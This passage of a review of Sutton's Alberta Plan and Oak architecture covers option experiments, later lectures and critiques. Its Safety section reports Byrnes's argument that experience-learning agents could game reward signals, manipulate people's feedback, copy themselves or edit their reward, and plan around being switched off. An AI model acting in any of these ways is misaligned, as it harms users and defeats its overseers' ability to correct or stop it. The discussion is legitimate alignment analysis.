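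All three eventually found the best route. Compared with having no option, the reward-respecting option made planning much faster and the shortest-path option made it slower. The shortest path ran through the patch with the penalty, so that option was rarely part of a good plan, and considering it took extra computation at every state. Raising the bonus weight w̄ from 1 to 10 still left an option that sped up planning. At 100, the bonus outweighed the penalty, so the option meant to respect reward also went through the patch.

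The four-room world was larger, and a move went in the intended direction only two times in three. The team used it to compare four ways of making options. Reward-respecting options, one for each of four hallways, gave the fastest planning, followed by shortest-path options. Eigenoptions, which an agent derives from how the states connect, without regard to reward, came third. Options from the option-critic, a method that learns options directly from the main reward, came last.

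Planning with single actions started slowly but finished slightly ahead of everything else. The researchers suspect this lead isn't real, because they were measuring the agent's own value estimates, some of which exceeded the highest value possible. Even so, in a world this small, options made planning faster but didn't improve the final plan.

The option-critic's poor result is also partly due to how it was tested. The option-critic learns accurate values only for the states it tends to visit, but the planner picked states at random from the whole grid. The researchers acknowledge that better search control might have helped.

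The speed comparison counts only planning, not the experience needed to learn the options and their models. That learning wouldn't be worthwhile for a single fixed task. It becomes worthwhile if the agent reuses its models many times as its values change, which is the situation the plan is designed for, but the experiments didn't include changing rewards. In the experiments, the agent also learned its options first, then their models, and then planned. Under temporal uniformity, all of this has to happen at once, so the planner would rely on models of options that are still changing. The researchers thought that running the stages together looked straightforward but would doubtless raise new issues.

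They also used discounted episodes, although the plan calls for average reward, and this could change which options the agent learns. Suppose the robot normally earns 0.5 per step and the free detour takes ten steps longer than the crowded route. Under average reward, the robot would miss out on 5 by taking the detour but lose only 4 in the crowd, so the crowded route becomes better.

Another limitation is that the researchers picked the features. They knew that hallways matter and gave the agent a subtask for each one. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026), a paper on option discovery, criticizes STOMP for assuming a ready-made list of state variables and treating every one as a goal. This criticism applies to the 2022 experiments, but the Alberta Plan uses only the highest-ranked features and leaves the agent to find them. The paper argues that a goal involving all the state variables amounts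 to reaching one particular state and loses the benefit of abstraction, so its agent learns goals that depend on only a few.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that takes nearly the opposite approach to reward. Wayfarer derives its options from a representation that ignores reward, and uses reward only when its main network estimates the value of each option. The paper criticizes methods such as the option-critic for having nothing to learn from when rewards are rare. Reward-respecting subtasks seem to share some of this weakness. If the robot has never received a reward, w_i may never have risen above zero, so there is no past high from which to set a bonus. The gridworld experiments avoided this problem because the researchers set w̄ by hand.

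### Step 11: Oak

The STOMP progression runs in one direction, from features to plans. Step 11 adds feedback to produce Oak, short for "Options and Knowledge". The knowledge is what the agent believes its options will lead to, which is contained in the transition model.

An Oak agent continually assesses how useful its features, subtasks, options and option models are. It re-ranks features by how much they help learning and planning. If an option's model never affects planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and its subtask, and uses the space for a feature that hasn't yet had a subtask. For example, if the robot has learned to drive to a vending machine but no plan ever uses that skill, the vending-machine feature loses its subtask and the loading-dock feature may get one.

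This process is meant to build on itself. Features that prove useful become material for more abstract features, which lead to longer skills and a higher-level model. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton sees the process as open-ended, limited only by computing power.

The Alberta Plan gives no formula for an element's usefulness, and one may be hard to find. A route to the fire exit could go unused for years and still be worth keeping, but an agent that judged elements by recent use would discard it. Continual backpropagation similarly judges a unit only by its current contribution. Because space is limited, an agent can't entirely avoid discarding elements worth keeping.

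Step 11 also introduces an option keyboard, from a 2019 paper by André Barreto and colleagues. Each subtask has a key, and the agent can play several at once, like a chord. The agent specifies an option with a list of numbers, one for each subtask. For a robot with keys for "at the lift" and "battery full", the list (1, 1) specifies an option that pursues both.

Sutton and colleagues propose two designs. The first learns a separate option for each key and plays a chord by blending them according to a fixed rule. This requires less learning, but a blend of "drive to the lift" and "drive to the charger" could leave the robot switching back and forth between the two. The second treats the chord as a new subtask, in which the robot earns its usual reward and, on stopping, a bonus for the sum of the two features. It could then learn to charge first and go to the lift afterwards. But there is far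 more to learn, since ten keys allow 1,023 chords even if each key is only on or off. In both designs, the transition model uses the list of numbers to identify the chord and learns what happens when the agent plays it.

### Step 12: amplifying another agent

The last step shifts the focus from an agent's own reward to how it can help a second agent, human or machine. Sutton and colleagues want to demonstrate an agent that makes the second one faster and better at decisions "in non-trivial ways", but they don't define a test for this.

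The Alberta Plan describes two versions. The "exo-cerebellum", named after the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, would mainly learn features and make predictions, leaving the decisions to its partner. For example, a prosthetic arm might predict which joint its wearer is about to use and have it ready. The "exo-cortex" would also form policies and plan, so it could work out a course of action for its partner.

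Predictive help is the closer of the two to existing work. As an early example, the plan cites 2022 experiments by Pilarski and colleagues in which one agent learned GVFs and sent signals based on them to another agent that made the decisions. Step 12 can begin before Oak is finished, since the plan specifies the agent from Step 10 for the demonstration. The plan also suggests that intelligence amplification and robotics should eventually have their own sequences of steps alongside the main one.

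### Oak since 2022

Sutton has restated Oak in a series of lectures, including at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton in August 2025 and at NeurIPS that December. In the NeurIPS abstract, Oak has three defining features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent creates abstractions through a five-stage progression called FC-STOMP. The added FC stands for feature construction, now the first stage.

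The changes are mostly of emphasis. Step 1 already covered learned step sizes and Step 2 covered feature finding, and Sutton, Machado and colleagues had suggested the name FCSTOMP in their paper on subtasks. But the 2022 progression began with features that the agent already had, and the experiments could supply them. The new version makes feature finding part of the architecture, so a demonstration with hand-picked hallways no longer covers the whole progression. According to the abstract, the agent learns its step sizes by "online cross-validation", meaning it judges a step size by whether learning from past examples helps on the next one.

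Sutton repeated the five stages at MIT on May 13, 2026. The abstract from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, described the first as "create a new feature". He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy as an example of a mind setting its own problems. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he named two missing parts, reliable continual learning in neural networks and a way to generate new features from existing ones. He called the lack of reliable continual learning "the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples". He still thought the core of an AI might fit in about five pages of code. Some outsiders, however, object that Oak builds in too much structure.

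As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working Oak agent or a demonstration of the full progression with all its stages running together. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to implement the architecture. The closest thing to public code for it is a Python package by an independent developer. Its documentation, *oak*, divides each time step into six phases: the agent perceives, learns, grows new features and options, plans, acts, and then prunes what it doesn't need.

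The package supplies this loop but not the algorithms. Its download page, *Interfaces and reference wiring for a prototype OaK agent*, describes it as "intentionally interface-focused". Users have to write the parts that find features, learn options and judge usefulness. The documentation suggests starting with a fixed list of features and no subtasks, which is enough to make the loop run. The slot for learned step sizes does nothing by default, and the ready-made training routine works in episodes. The package shows that the parts of Oak can fit together in a program, but this was not the main difficulty.

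Other groups have built individual pieces of this, and Sutton has understated their progress. He told Sequoia Capital that there were "no instances" of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is a counterexample, since it learned models of Go, chess and Atari games several years ago and planned with them. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself.

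Even the narrower claim is doubtful. *OptionZero* (2025) extends MuZero with a network that proposes sequences of moves, and trains the model to predict the result of a whole sequence as well as a single move. The agent therefore finds its own extended actions, learns what they do and plans with them. These actions are simpler than Oak's options, because each is a fixed list of moves with a maximum length. A robot following such a list to the lift couldn't steer around someone who stepped into its path, but it could if it were following an option with its own policy. OptionZero also doesn't derive its sequences from features it is trying to attain, so it has no equivalent of the loop in which successful plans shape the next generation of features.

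## How outsiders have received the plan

Most critics have responded to Oak or to Sutton's wider views, so their objections apply only indirectly to the 2022 plan. Sutton has answered them mainly in talks and interviews.

### Does Oak build in too much?

TalkRL interviewed Jake Beck and Alex Goldie just after they heard Sutton's Oak lecture at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference. Beck found it odd that Sutton spent much of the lecture on the bitter lesson, warning against building structure into a learner, and then presented an architecture full of structure. Goldie agreed, and thought that relying on handcrafted rules would limit what such agents could achieve.

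Both prefer meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. The designer trains a network with memory on a very large number of tasks and expects planning and skills to emerge because they help. The designer only has to make sure the network is capable of the necessary computation. Their evidence is that a trained language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Goldie added that most breakthroughs in the past decade of deep learning came from reducing structure and using more data.

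This is an objection to Oak, and so to Steps 10 and 11 of the plan. In Step 1, the agent already learns its own step sizes, which is a little of what Beck and Goldie want.

Cornelius Braun, who also attended, recalled Sutton saying that people may build in assumptions but shouldn't be proud of it. In his MIT lecture the following May, The Tech reported, Sutton said he wanted a design that "contains nothing specific to the world". His example of the wrong approach was hand-programmed edge detection in computer vision, which models that learned their own image processing later outperformed. Oak prescribes how the agent makes skills, but the agent learns the skills themselves from experience, so Oak has no equivalent of an edge detector.

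That is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring the bitter lesson, because the lesson was about knowledge of particular domains. But it doesn't show that Oak's procedure is good. A fixed way of making skills could hold an agent back just as a fixed edge detector did, and testing this would require a working Oak agent.

Meta-learning has a drawback too, as Beck himself pointed out. The more of the learning algorithm a system has to learn, the more work moves into a large training phase before deployment, which Sutton wants to avoid. Beck felt that the lecture left this tension unresolved. Khurram Javed suggested a way to resolve it when he spoke to Sequoia Capital a year later. He said that earlier meta-learning research assumed a distribution of problems to practise on, whereas Oak Lab wants an agent to learn how to learn from its single stream of experience. IDBD, the algorithm from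 Step 1, does this for step sizes, but learning how to plan in the same way would be much harder.

Robin Chauhan, the podcast's host, then raised Joseph Modayil's argument that a squirrel became intelligent without reading the internet. Beck replied that his recipe doesn't need the internet either, though discarding language models would be "throwing away a present". Goldie objected that a baby squirrel isn't a randomly initialized network, because evolution has given it behaviours to start learning from. Goldie sees evolution as another case of meta-learning.

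The squirrel shows that intelligence doesn't require text, but not that an agent can start from almost nothing. Evolution doesn't clearly support Goldie's side either. If animals are born with structure that helps them learn, designers have a reason to supply some too, but they still have to decide whether to write it by hand or search for it.

Chauhan was also surprised that other agents played such a small part in Oak, since human intelligence may have evolved to meet social needs. This criticism applies less to the plan, because one of its four commitments concerns environments that contain other agents.

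### Human data and language models

In the plan itself, Sutton and colleagues made only the cautious claim that methods relying on human input typically don't scale.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and his former student David Silver, who is known for his work on AlphaGo, argue that imitating people probably can't, by itself, produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They say that new theorems and technologies aren't in existing text, and that AI developers will soon have used up the best data. An agent trained only on human thought from 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newtonian terms, and it would need contact with the real world to get any further.

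Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in human ratings. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the agent can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if the scores come from people who have eaten the cakes. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward "grounded" because it measures a consequence of what the agent did.

In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton and suggested that a language model could be the base on which an agent then learns from experience (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). Sutton disagreed. He argued that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen, and has no goal by which to tell good actions from bad ones. He didn't count predicting the next word as a goal because it doesn't change the world, and he said that trying to do without a goal is "starting in the wrong place".

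Patel pointed to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a model had won gold and, he argued, clearly had the goal of getting the problems right. Language models have since gone from competition problems to proving results that had been open for decades. Sutton replied to Patel that mathematics is different because finding a proof is more like standard planning. He told Sequoia Capital that in mathematics, as in Go, the rules determine exactly what each move leads to, so the agent has a perfect transition model from the start. No one can give a robot such a model of a busy street.

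The mathematical results count against Sutton's claim that language models are the wrong place to start. These systems began with human writing, improved through reinforcement learning, and found proofs that nobody had written down. But *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicted roughly this. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-made proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Sutton expects methods based on human knowledge to plateau eventually, but in mathematics they hadn't by late 2026.

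The results don't bear on his point about transition models, since a proof checker supplies the model. They also provide little evidence about whether an agent can keep learning after deployment. The plan's narrower claim, that human input typically doesn't scale, is harder to judge. Far more of the recent progress came from computation than from additional human examples, which fits the claim, but that computation depended heavily on what the models had first learned from human text.

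In a 2026 speech Sutton argued that generative AI alone can't make discoveries. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he wants a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones without human help. It seems right that a model that only imitates its training data can't evaluate its variations, but this rules out very few systems. A language model that proposes proofs, checks them and learns from the successes does all three, at least during training.

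### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's deeper argument is that the world is too complex for any agent to know it more than approximately. This is the big world hypothesis, which Amii reported as the Big World Problem. Sutton and Javed support it by arguing that two equally complex minds can't fully model each other, so neither can have a complete model of a world that includes the other.

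Sutton and Javed object to synthetic data, which AI developers generate by computer to supplement human text. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital suggested that developers could produce unlimited synthetic worlds. Sutton answered that any program for generating a world is small compared with the real world and will get much of it wrong. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, before a drone could learn to navigate by echolocation, as bats do, somebody would have to work out the right data for it.

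Huang gave a good counterexample: self-driving cars, which some companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed replied that this takes a large team of engineers to keep finding and fixing the simulation's errors. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience, which is the purpose of the plan's transition model. His reply implies that simulation works where a company can afford the engineers, so the case for the plan is strongest where hiring them would be too expensive.

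The hypothesis is a good reason to keep learning after deployment, but it doesn't rule out learning from human data beforehand. Javed accepts this, and told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pre-training as they want, but that his "big disagreement" is with stopping there. His position is much milder than the one Sutton took with Patel.

Beck also disagrees with Sutton and Javed about what counts as learning. Language models can take in new information through their prompts and through stored memories about a user. Beck considers a model that adapts to its prompt to be learning continually already. Sutton and Javed say the weights have to change, because that is where a model forms new concepts. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. He thinks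 such deep relearning requires more than extra context. Nobody disputes that current models are limited in this respect, but how much the limitation matters depends on the task. A personal assistant may only need to remember facts, while a robot with a worn motor has to relearn a skill.

### No agent yet combines the parts

In October 2026, a group based mainly at the London company FractalBrain criticized the whole field of continual reinforcement learning in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026). The paper lists ten properties that an agent should have in order to learn throughout one unbroken life. The agent should learn online, without resets or any outside signal that its task has changed. It should keep useful abilities while acquiring new ones, within fixed limits on memory and computation. It should organize its computation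 in levels, choose what to sense, remember things over long delays, learn skills before any reward makes them useful, predict the results of its actions, weigh competing outcomes, and coordinate several plans at different timescales.

They know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all ten items on their list. That means little by itself, since they chose the list and accept that an agent might learn continually without every item on it. Their stronger point is that solutions to separate problems don't automatically combine. For example, freezing part of a network protects old skills but stops the agent from revising them. Giving each task its own section of the network avoids interference, but the network then grows with every task.

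They raise a similar problem with continual backpropagation. It evaluates units by their current contribution, so it doesn't protect abilities the agent may need again later. The researchers also gave the network some help in the tests by resetting or extending its outputs whenever new classes arrived in the image experiments, and by having the simulated ant learn in ordinary episodes.

A learner by Anand and Precup comes closer to the conditions that Meinert and colleagues want. It adds a slowly changing value estimate to a fast one that adapts to current conditions. In one experiment, it learned in a single uninterrupted run while the rewards changed without warning. But it only learns values, so an agent would still need the other parts.

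The plan proposes working on components and complete systems at once, which is a sensible response, but its authors have so far published far more on components. An Oak agent would need most of the ten properties at once, so the criticism applies fully to Oak. Meinert and colleagues also want agents to acquire skills independently of the reward that later makes those skills useful, whereas Oak's subtasks keep the original reward throughout.

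Meinert and colleagues are closer to Beck than to Sutton on whether online learning requires changing weights. They count a change in memory or other internal state as online learning, as long as new evidence can keep affecting what the agent does.

### Safety

Sutton and colleagues acknowledge in the plan that people could abuse powerful AI and that its consequences are hard to foresee. They still write that they are "convinced" that more far-sighted intelligence will be good for the world overall, though they don't defend this view there.

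Silver and Sutton discuss the risks at more length. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They also see three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward function gradually, by trial and error. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow down an AI that is trying to improve itself.

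The second benefit depends on a two-level scheme. A user might ask for help getting fit, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback would then adjust how the network combines those signals. Similarly, if an agent told to make paperclips built factories that alarmed people, their feedback would change its reward. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want.

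Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the proposed reward scheme would fail. Byrnes works full-time on aligning the type of agent Silver and Sutton describe, and agrees with them that it is probably the future of AI. His first objection is that agents find ways to earn reward that nobody intended. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes human approval, the agent could pressure or manipulate people into giving it. Adjusting the mix of reward signals doesn't help if every available mix rewards something dangerous.

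His second objection concerns the value function, the agent's learned estimate of future reward. The agent uses this estimate to judge imagined outcomes when it plans, but the estimate may be wrong for situations the agent has never encountered. People show a similar mismatch between learned values and actual reward when they avoid an addictive drug that they know would feel good. An AI's learned values might favour a plan to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function. The actual reward would correct the estimate only after the AI had carried out the plan, which could be too late.

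Developers now deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and then fail, because a sufficiently good planner will treat being switched off as an obstacle to plan around.

Byrnes's argument about the era of experience also applies to the plan, because the plan's base agent learns value functions, plans with them and tries to maximize a reward that the plan treats as given. If he is right, the plan's first commitment, learning from experience, creates a safety problem. He thinks today's language models are mostly decent because they learned their habits from human writing. An agent that learned from its own experience instead would lose that source of decency, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would replace it.

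The commitment to constant learning partly helps. In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes noted that when a continual learner does something unfamiliar, it learns from the result, so the situation stops being unfamiliar. The exceptions are situations the agent deliberately avoids and actions nobody can undo. He also argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that open-ended learning creates severe alignment problems of its own, which is directly relevant to Oak because it is meant to keep inventing new subtasks and concepts.

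Silver and Sutton's third benefit, the slowness of physical experiments, also fits the plan poorly. Planning is meant to let an agent improve without acting in the world, so physical experiments limit the speed of its improvement less as its transition model gets better.

Sutton has replied to such worries mostly by questioning the fear behind them. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat is a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a 2023 panel he rejected the assumption that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic. He argued that people live together despite having different goals, and that AI agents could too. The Shanghai Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he called for "decentralized cooperation" in place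 of a common purpose. The abstract of a 2026 talk, IPAM's *Richard Sutton*, states that AI may be the inevitable next step in the universe's development and that, if so, people should embrace it with courage and pride.

Byrnes replies that cooperation depends on power as well as goodwill. Europeans could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land and goods. He also thinks Sutton overlooks a choice between racing ahead and banning advanced AI forever, which is to work out how to make it care about people. Byrnes doesn't believe Sutton wants human extinction.

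Sutton's analogy to people with different goals is weakest for a superintelligent agent, which is the most dangerous case. People coexist partly because none of them is overwhelmingly stronger than the rest, and such an agent might be. Sutton's replies are about how people should regard AI and share a world with it, while Byrnes asks what reward the agent should have. The two-level scheme is the closest Sutton has come to answering that question, but it doesn't deal with an agent that manipulates its own feedback. The objection is to what the plan is meant to lead to. Its present experiments don't pose this danger, since a small robot learning to walk can't plan around its off switch.

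### Who has taken up the plan

Other researchers have used parts of the plan more readily than the whole. *Position*, the 2026 paper on deployed systems, cites it as a long-term plan for agents capable of open-ended learning. The paper's practical advice is close to Step 1. It repeats Degris and colleagues' warning about RMSProp and Adam, and suggests IDBD and its successors as possible ways to adjust a learner's settings during deployment. Meinert and colleagues also discuss continual backpropagation as one of several ways to keep a network adaptable.

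Sutton's invited lectures at NeurIPS and MIT and the independent developer's software package suggest more interest in Oak than in the plan's twelve steps. Amii describes Sutton's work with Carmack at Keen as "documented in part in The Alberta Plan", but this is weak evidence of outside adoption because Sutton brought the ideas to Keen himself.

"The Alberta Plan for AI Research" stated in 2022 that like-minded people "throughout the world" were already pursuing the plan. Many groups work on the same problems, but apart from Openmind and Oak Lab, both of which Sutton co-founded, no organization appears to have publicly adopted the twelve steps as its programme.
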